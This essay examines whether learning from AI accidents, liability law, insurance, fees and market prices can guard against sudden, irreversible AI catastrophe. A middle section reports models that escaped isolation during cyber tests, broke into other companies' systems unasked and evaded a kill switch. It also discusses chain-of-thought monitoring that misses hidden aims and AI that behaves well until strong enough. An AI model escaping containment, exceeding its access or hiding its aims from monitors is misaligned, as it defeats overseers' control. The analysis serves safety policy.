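Both theories are also about the use of AI across the economy, and in both, slow adoption limits the damage because fewer sectors are exposed. Slow adoption would give less protection against a system that became dangerous while a company was still training it.

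### When nobody has time to react

Learning after the event cannot help if the event is both sudden and irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, show mathematically that if no monitor can intercept an irreversible event and its timing does not depend on the monitoring, the chance that it eventually happens is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. People can reduce that chance only by acting in advance, for instance by removing a dangerous capability or depending less on any one model.

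Suppose AI has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster that operators could catch in time, and a 0.2 per cent chance of causing one that happens too fast for them to catch. Perfect monitoring would lower the total risk from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent a year, but the remaining risk would still add up to about 18 per cent over a century.

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, so its practical relevance depends on how many catastrophes would meet them. Few would happen without any preparation. Someone planning to release a virus has to obtain materials and make it, and a monitor that detects this can prevent the release. But an AI system that had secretly copied itself to thousands of computers might leave much less time between the first visible sign and the point of no return.

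Computer scientists have faced the same difficulty in designing machines that learn. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), nearly all learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try every action, because it can always make up for a bad result later. The assumption fails when an error is permanent, such as a fatal crash by a self-driving car.

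One illustration of the problem is a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high rewards forever ("Heaven") and the other to low rewards forever ("Hell"). No algorithm can learn which is which without risking Hell. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by judging a learner only on how well it does from its current position. By that standard, a learner in Hell is doing perfectly, because no available action would be better.

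Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the learner can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases. This requires the learner to recognise unfamiliar situations and the mentor to know which actions to avoid. Developers of the first AI system able to overpower humanity would have no mentor who had handled one before. They would have to rely on theory, experience with weaker systems, and perhaps advice from AI systems they already trusted.

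### Could preventing small accidents be a mistake?

If people learn from accidents, preventing the small ones might leave them unprepared for a large one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this argument in the paper that introduced their survival stories. They think that humanity may need to ban research that makes AI more capable, and that the public is unlikely to support a ban before seeing AI do serious harm. Safety work that prevents minor accidents could therefore increase the risk of extinction. They suggest letting some accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban.

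Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent with a clear warning and 10 per cent without one, and safety work cuts the chance of a warning from 60 to 30 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe then rises from 5.2 to 7.6 per cent. But this assumes that the work does nothing to prevent the catastrophe itself. If it also halved the chance of catastrophe in both cases, the overall chance would fall to 3.8 per cent. The safety work would have to cut the chance in both cases by about a third to make up for the lost warnings.

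In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred raise several objections. Allowing serious harm to people for an uncertain political benefit is hard to justify. The accident would also have to be the right size. Companies could dismiss a small one as a glitch they had fixed, and after a very large one it might be too late to act. Their most serious objection is that there may be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI system could behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to.

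Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use public anger about job losses to build support for a ban, because they think companies would find those losses harder to explain away. A less drastic way to keep the warnings is for developers to publish their near misses, as several did in 2026, so that others learn from failures that hurt nobody.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced for the test. The models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI gains power only when people give it, although the models gained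 access to some computers and did not take lasting control of anything.

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

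The incident also revealed that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every model that used tools. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

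An hour is far shorter than the 18 months in the earlier example, but whether it is short enough depends on what the model is doing. Harm that doubles every six months hardly grows in an hour, while a computer worm that doubles its copies every five minutes would end the hour with 4,096 times as many.

The system also relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims in this way.

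A second escape followed on 20 September. An AI agent in a training run found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"), adds that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier one but abandoned the training run.

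OpenAI seems to have learned since July, but only in a limited way. It had spent weeks strengthening its isolation, yet the agent escaped by a different route, even though its training had penalised escape attempts. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. Each incident helped OpenAI fix a particular weakness but did not remove the tendency that had led the models to look for one.

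The September pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had also decided that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it.

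Anthropic had similar trouble, but its case gives less reason to expect that people will notice incidents. According to the same Chinese report, the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped the test environment because the isolation was misconfigured. Two outside companies had not noticed that Anthropic's models had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. If the people who run the affected computers can miss an intrusion by a model that was not trying to hide, they are more likely to miss one by a model that is.

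These events show that AI developers can detect a dangerous failure, stop profitable work and improve their safeguards within weeks. They are weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because the models could not resist when people switched them off, so the last of the four conditions was easily met. Nobody has tested that condition against a system that can resist.

### Acting before an incident

The October 2026 emergency over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, began with the discovery of two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them using AI models from OpenAI and Google, and the language's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. Word had leaked early, so website owners were racing attackers who also had AI. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget.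 Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, SC Media UK reported.

Several things made this flaw easier to correct. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong, a short piece of code could fix it, and thousands of organisations could install the fix without waiting for one another. The flaw also didn't interfere with the repair. People who discovered that a widely used AI model had dangerous aims would know much less about how to repair it, and might be unable to stop using it while they tried.

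Amodei wants to build a delay into AI development whether or not anything has gone wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a figure that Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, takes from a Reuters report. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks a halt is impossible and would sacrifice large benefits.

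The wait would limit how many generations of AI could appear during a slow response. If building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow six generations in 18 months, a 60-day wait would allow nine, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 39. Real models take months to build, so the numbers would be lower, but AI that speeds up AI research would make the wait a larger share of the time between generations.

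A compulsory wait is useful only if people can discover the danger during it, which in Gans's terms means learning in the laboratory. Sixty days may be enough to test whether a model can write malicious software, but it may not be enough to find out whether the model is hiding its aims, since researchers do not yet have a reliable test for that.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident or specific threat prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), so this is a rare case of a company slowing down before an accident. The delay was voluntary, and six weeks is a long time when leading American AI companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor that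 preferred to keep going would need another reason to wait, such as a law, the threat of damages or higher insurance premiums.

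## Do liability, insurance and market prices work if no one is left to collect?

Liability law gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they do to others. Suppose an AI developer could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion accident. The safeguard would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, which is more than it costs. The developer would save money by skipping it if victims could not sue, but would choose to buy it if it had to pay full damages, and no regulator would need to know how the safeguard worked.

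This reasoning fails if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the harm it causes. The threat of damages then does not fully deter it, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The table applies the idea to a firm worth $800 billion. The extinction row counts only the lives of about 340 million Americans, at $10 million each.

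| A 1 per cent chance of | Expected harm | What the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion of damage | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $5 trillion of damage | $50 billion | At most $8 billion |
| $50 trillion of damage | $500 billion | At most $8 billion |
| Human extinction | $34 trillion | Nothing |

The firm would refuse to spend $10 billion to remove the risk of $5 trillion in damage, although doing so would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. Once the damage exceeds everything the firm owns, a worse accident does not increase what it pays. After extinction it would pay nothing, because there would be no victims left to bring a claim and no court to hear it.

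The firm's owners would still have a lot to lose, including the company and their own lives. But they face that loss with or without liability law, and it is a tiny part of the total loss. Liability is supposed to make them consider everyone else's loss too, but it has the least effect when that loss is so great that no one is left to collect.

### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a developer's conduct caused a small accident and could also have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the larger risk.

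A developer's conduct might carry a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe for which nobody could collect, with an expected harm of $50 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. To make the developer expect to pay $50 billion, a court would have to award $500 billion after a near miss, which an $800 billion firm could just about pay. If the chance of a near miss were only 5 per cent, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the firm would again be unable to pay in full.

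The sums involved in extinction are far too large for the scheme. Even with a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the firm's expected payment could not exceed $80 billion, which covers an extinction risk of about one in 42,500 by the measure in the table. The scheme would still be much better than charging nothing.

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would have to guess how closely an accident was related to a catastrophe, and their guesses would vary widely. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Trout also doubts that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks would be easy to find. This may be the most serious objection, because an AI system that behaved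 well until it could win would cause no near misses. A firm might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

Robin Hanson's "foom liability" would rely less on estimated probabilities. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for each such disaster. He would impose extra damages when an AI harms someone and any of eight warning signs is present, such as the owner's failure to monitor the AI. The extra damages would be higher for closer misses.

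In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. This is close to what Hanson had in mind, because the victim could sue and OpenAI had not monitored every model that used tools. The September escape apparently hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have paid nothing for it under Hanson's scheme, even though it was a warning.

### What insurers can and cannot correct

Governments could require AI developers to buy liability insurance, as many require drivers to. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care because someone else will pay. But insurers can reduce accidents by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, making them bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover them.

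*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. In some industries, insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In others, they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product fails them but have less reason to punish it for harming someone else.

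Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof firm more careful only if the cover exceeds what the firm could pay itself. Suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover. A start-up worth $1 billion with a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage would face a fair premium of $1 billion, instead of an expected loss of $10 million. The law would hardly change costs for a firm worth $800 billion, which already stands to lose the $100 billion. The law would have to require more than $800 billion of cover to make that firm more careful.

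Insurers might still improve the larger firm's decisions in other ways. Trout argues that AI companies are racing for market share, that their founders tend to be overconfident, and that each company does too little safety research because rivals share the benefits. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made all of them safer. Trout therefore recommends requiring a few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He would not let a company meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund his research.

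According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), the largest AI companies cannot buy as much insurance against AI risks as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable data on losses and fear that the losses could be enormous. They had the same trouble with cyberattacks, and cover became easier to buy as attacks accumulated and insurers learned from them, but they cannot learn about extinction this way.

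An insurer whose policy pays up to $100 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 billion or $5 trillion, and it pays nothing if everyone dies. A premium based on expected claims therefore includes no charge for extinction. The insurer would reduce that risk only if the precautions it demanded against smaller accidents happened to prevent extinction as well.

### Paying in advance

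Governments act as insurers of last resort when private companies cannot cover a risk, as the United States does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout's 2024 proposal would extend this to AI. Before training a model above a certain size, each developer would pay a fee based on the estimated chance and cost of a disaster.

The fee could influence the developer even if nobody survived to make a claim. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. For extinction, then, the insurance programme is really a tax on risk, and Trout accepts that description. A badly set fee has little effect on safety. American nuclear operators, for example, paid according to the maximum power of each plant, which gave them no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it.

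To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Nobody could pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so Trout proposes paying the experts as soon as they have answered, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40 per cent of experts say that the risk is above one in a thousand, and the group had predicted that only 20 per cent would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus.

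In theory, under this method each expert does best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. But the method cannot correct a mistake that the experts honestly share.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public grants for projects that several developers support. If ten companies each gave $1 million to a project, the usual formula would bring its total funding to $100 million, whereas a single company's gift of $10 million would attract no public money. This rewards research useful to the whole industry.

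The size of the fee would depend on the estimated probability of extinction. Counting only American lives again, a one in 100,000 chance would cost a developer $34 billion for a single training run, and a one in 10 million chance would cost $340 million. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more than a factor of 100, so the same programme could be a minor expense for developers or effectively ban them from training models.

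Supporters of "apocalypse insurance" would have developers pay the people they endanger, rather than pay the government. If a developer imposed a one in 10,000 risk of death on everyone, each American would receive about $1,000, for a total of $340 billion. The idea appeals to some libertarians because developers would have to buy the right to impose the risk from the people who bear it, and those people would not have to trust a regulator to protect them.

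People would not all accept the same price for bearing the risk, however. If a developer needed everyone's consent, one person could block a project that billions wanted. A developer that paid everyone an average price would still endanger people who had refused. Developers also keep only part of the value they create, so charging them in full for the risk could stop projects whose total benefits exceeded the charge. If the risk of death were large enough, many people would not accept any sum.

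### Why nobody can win a bet on extinction

Courts, insurers and governments all need an estimate of the risk. Market prices often provide one, because better-informed people can profit by trading. But a contract that pays $100 if humanity is extinct by 2040 would be worth nothing even to someone who thought extinction had a 50 per cent chance, because no one would be alive to collect. A price of zero would therefore not show that traders thought extinction was unlikely.

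*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the general rule that an asset's price depends on what it pays in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much people in that future would value extra money. People value extra money highly in a depression, so they pay more for assets that keep their value in one, but extra money is worth nothing after extinction.

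Some asset prices could still move before a catastrophe. Shares might fall if an AI system caused a serious accident, governments closed the leading AI companies, or investors became frightened. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to say whether they are "short the market". A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Cowen's challenge is a fair test of anyone who expects a visible crisis first, because they could collect their profits while money was still useful.

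Timing is a serious obstacle. Someone who shorts $100 of shares that then rise by 15 per cent a year for five years has to pay $201 to buy them back. The short seller may be right that the shares will eventually crash, but could run out of money before they do.

Many people who fear that AI might kill everyone also expect it to become transformative and make companies very profitable first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied to Cowen in September that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia". For an investor, the expected profits matter more than the risk of extinction. Someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a tripling of share prices otherwise should buy shares, because they triple in every future in which money has any use.

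Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view is so hard to distinguish from optimism about AI. Cowen's challenge has force against people who expect AI to cause a long, visible decline, but little against those who expect a boom followed by sudden extinction.

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist receives the money first. An optimist could give a pessimist $100 to spend today in return for $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. This is a loan at about 7 per cent a year, so if enough people expected extinction, interest rates should rise.

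### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise at the prospect of AI either making the economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or killing everyone. They published this argument online in January 2023 and developed it in an academic paper.

Imagine someone deciding whether to save a little more this year. Saving means giving up some consumption now in return for more next year, with interest. The person should save until the two are worth the same:

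*u*′(*c*₀) = e^(−ρ) × e^(−*h*) × (1 + *r*) × *u*′(*c*₁)

Here *u*′ is the value of a little extra consumption, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are consumption this year and next, ρ is the discount rate, *h* is the hazard rate of extinction and *r* is the real interest rate. If consumption grows at rate *g*, the value of extra consumption falls by about θ × *g*, where θ is risk aversion. The equation then becomes approximately

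*r* = ρ + *h* + θ*g*.

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer next year or if they expect to die before then. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to persuade them to lend. The hazard rate adds to the discount rate here, as it does in the welfare formula.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example with a discount rate of 1 per cent and a θ of 1. Growth of 1 per cent a year then implies a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. With 1 per cent growth and a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 12 per cent. Since 30- to 50-year real rates were low in 2023, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making a huge mistake.

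They prefer interest rates to share prices because the effect on shares is ambiguous. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth could raise profits. But governments might seize those profits, or they might go to companies that the public cannot invest in. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. If θ is above 1, this outweighs the growth in profits and share prices fall. (One sentence in the 2023 draft states this condition the wrong way round.)

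### How much could interest rates reveal?

The figure of 31 per cent applies if investors are certain of explosive growth. A moderate chance of it raises interest rates surprisingly little. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years will be worthless if everyone dies before then. If the economy instead grows by 30 per cent a year, people will be more than 2,000 times as rich, and the payment will hardly matter to them. The bond's value today therefore comes almost entirely from the chance of an ordinary future.

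If investors come to believe there is a 10 per cent chance of either extreme, the bond loses about 10 per cent of its value. That loss, spread over 30 years, raises the bond's yearly interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

| Chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
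| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. This is strong evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI within 30 years, but much weaker evidence that they thought the chance was below 10 per cent. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or saving could easily hide a rise of a third of a percentage point.

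### Evidence and objections

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using forecasts for up to 89 countries and, where possible, inflation-protected bonds. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimates by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the variation in interest rates. The forecasts also provide no direct evidence about growth of 30 per cent.

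The evidence on how people respond to the prospect of death comes from individuals. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, and they saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a person who dies while others live on can leave money to their children, which nobody could do after extinction. Chow and colleagues also review Cold War surveys on the fear of nuclear war, but these show only correlations, and their findings, as reported in the 2023 draft, are mixed.

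Even if savers would respond as the theory predicts, traders may have little reason to find out how large the danger is. According to a comment published with Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, nobody will pay an analyst to discover whether the chance of the world ending is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. An investor who thinks a company's shares are too cheap can buy them and wait for the price to rise. But someone who correctly expects extinction can only spend more now, and one person's spending does not move interest rates.

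That objection is too strong if other investors might change their minds in time. When the interest rate on a 30-year bond rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about a quarter, so a trader who had shorted it could make a large profit while everyone was still alive. But the trader would be betting that other people will become afraid, rather than on extinction itself.

Interest rates can also fail to track expected growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This could matter partly because new products can keep extra money valuable however rich people become, a possibility Chow and colleagues discuss. Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. With a θ of 2 and a discount rate of 1 per cent, certain growth of 5 per cent implies an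 interest rate of 11 per cent. If growth still averages 5 per cent but has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 3 per cent.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which AI moves interest rates in opposite directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In that model, AI enriches people who own risky assets. Those who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more.

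### What happened when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term interest rates fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks, although under the simple theory good news about AI should have raised them. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

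The standard theory, taken literally, implies that investors responded to each release by expecting slower growth or by seeing less chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. If extreme outcomes alone explain the fall, investors must have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or nearly 3 points over all 30. That is hard to believe, because they would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

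Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds can partly test whether beliefs about extinction were responsible. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone would not affect the ratio of their prices. For longer-term bonds, that ratio did change around the releases, so something else must have contributed, such as lower expected inflation.

Wealthy investors may have saved part of their gains from AI, which would also lower interest rates. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the falling rates mean investors expect less growth. They suggest that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default, which did not change consistently around the releases.

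Real interest rates have nevertheless risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three days around each AI release, their own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across all releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

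Investors also learn about AI on other days, so these studies cannot rule out that AI has pushed rates up. But they do show that the rise in rates since 2020 is not reliable evidence that investors expect extinction or rapid growth.

### Which signals could work in time?

An incentive or a warning is useful only if it reaches people before the catastrophe. To make a developer more careful, it must also cost that developer more when its AI becomes more dangerous.

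| Signal | Can it work before extinction? | Does it charge the developer for the risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for the catastrophe itself | No, because collecting them needs survivors | No |
| Damages for near misses | Yes, if a near miss happens first | Yes, up to what the firm can pay |
| Insurance premiums | Yes | No, because the insurer would never pay a claim |
| Fees or compensation in advance | Yes | Yes, if the estimate is reasonable |
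| Share prices | Yes, but they could rise or fall | Only if investors expect a crisis or new rules first |
| Interest rates | Yes, but they also rise with expected growth | No, because all borrowers pay more |

Even if interest rates clearly reflected the risk of catastrophe, they would do little to discourage the developers responsible, because a higher rate would make hospitals more expensive to build as well as data centres. A fee on dangerous training runs would fall on the developer alone, but a government would have to base it on an estimate of the risk and impose it before any catastrophe could confirm that estimate.
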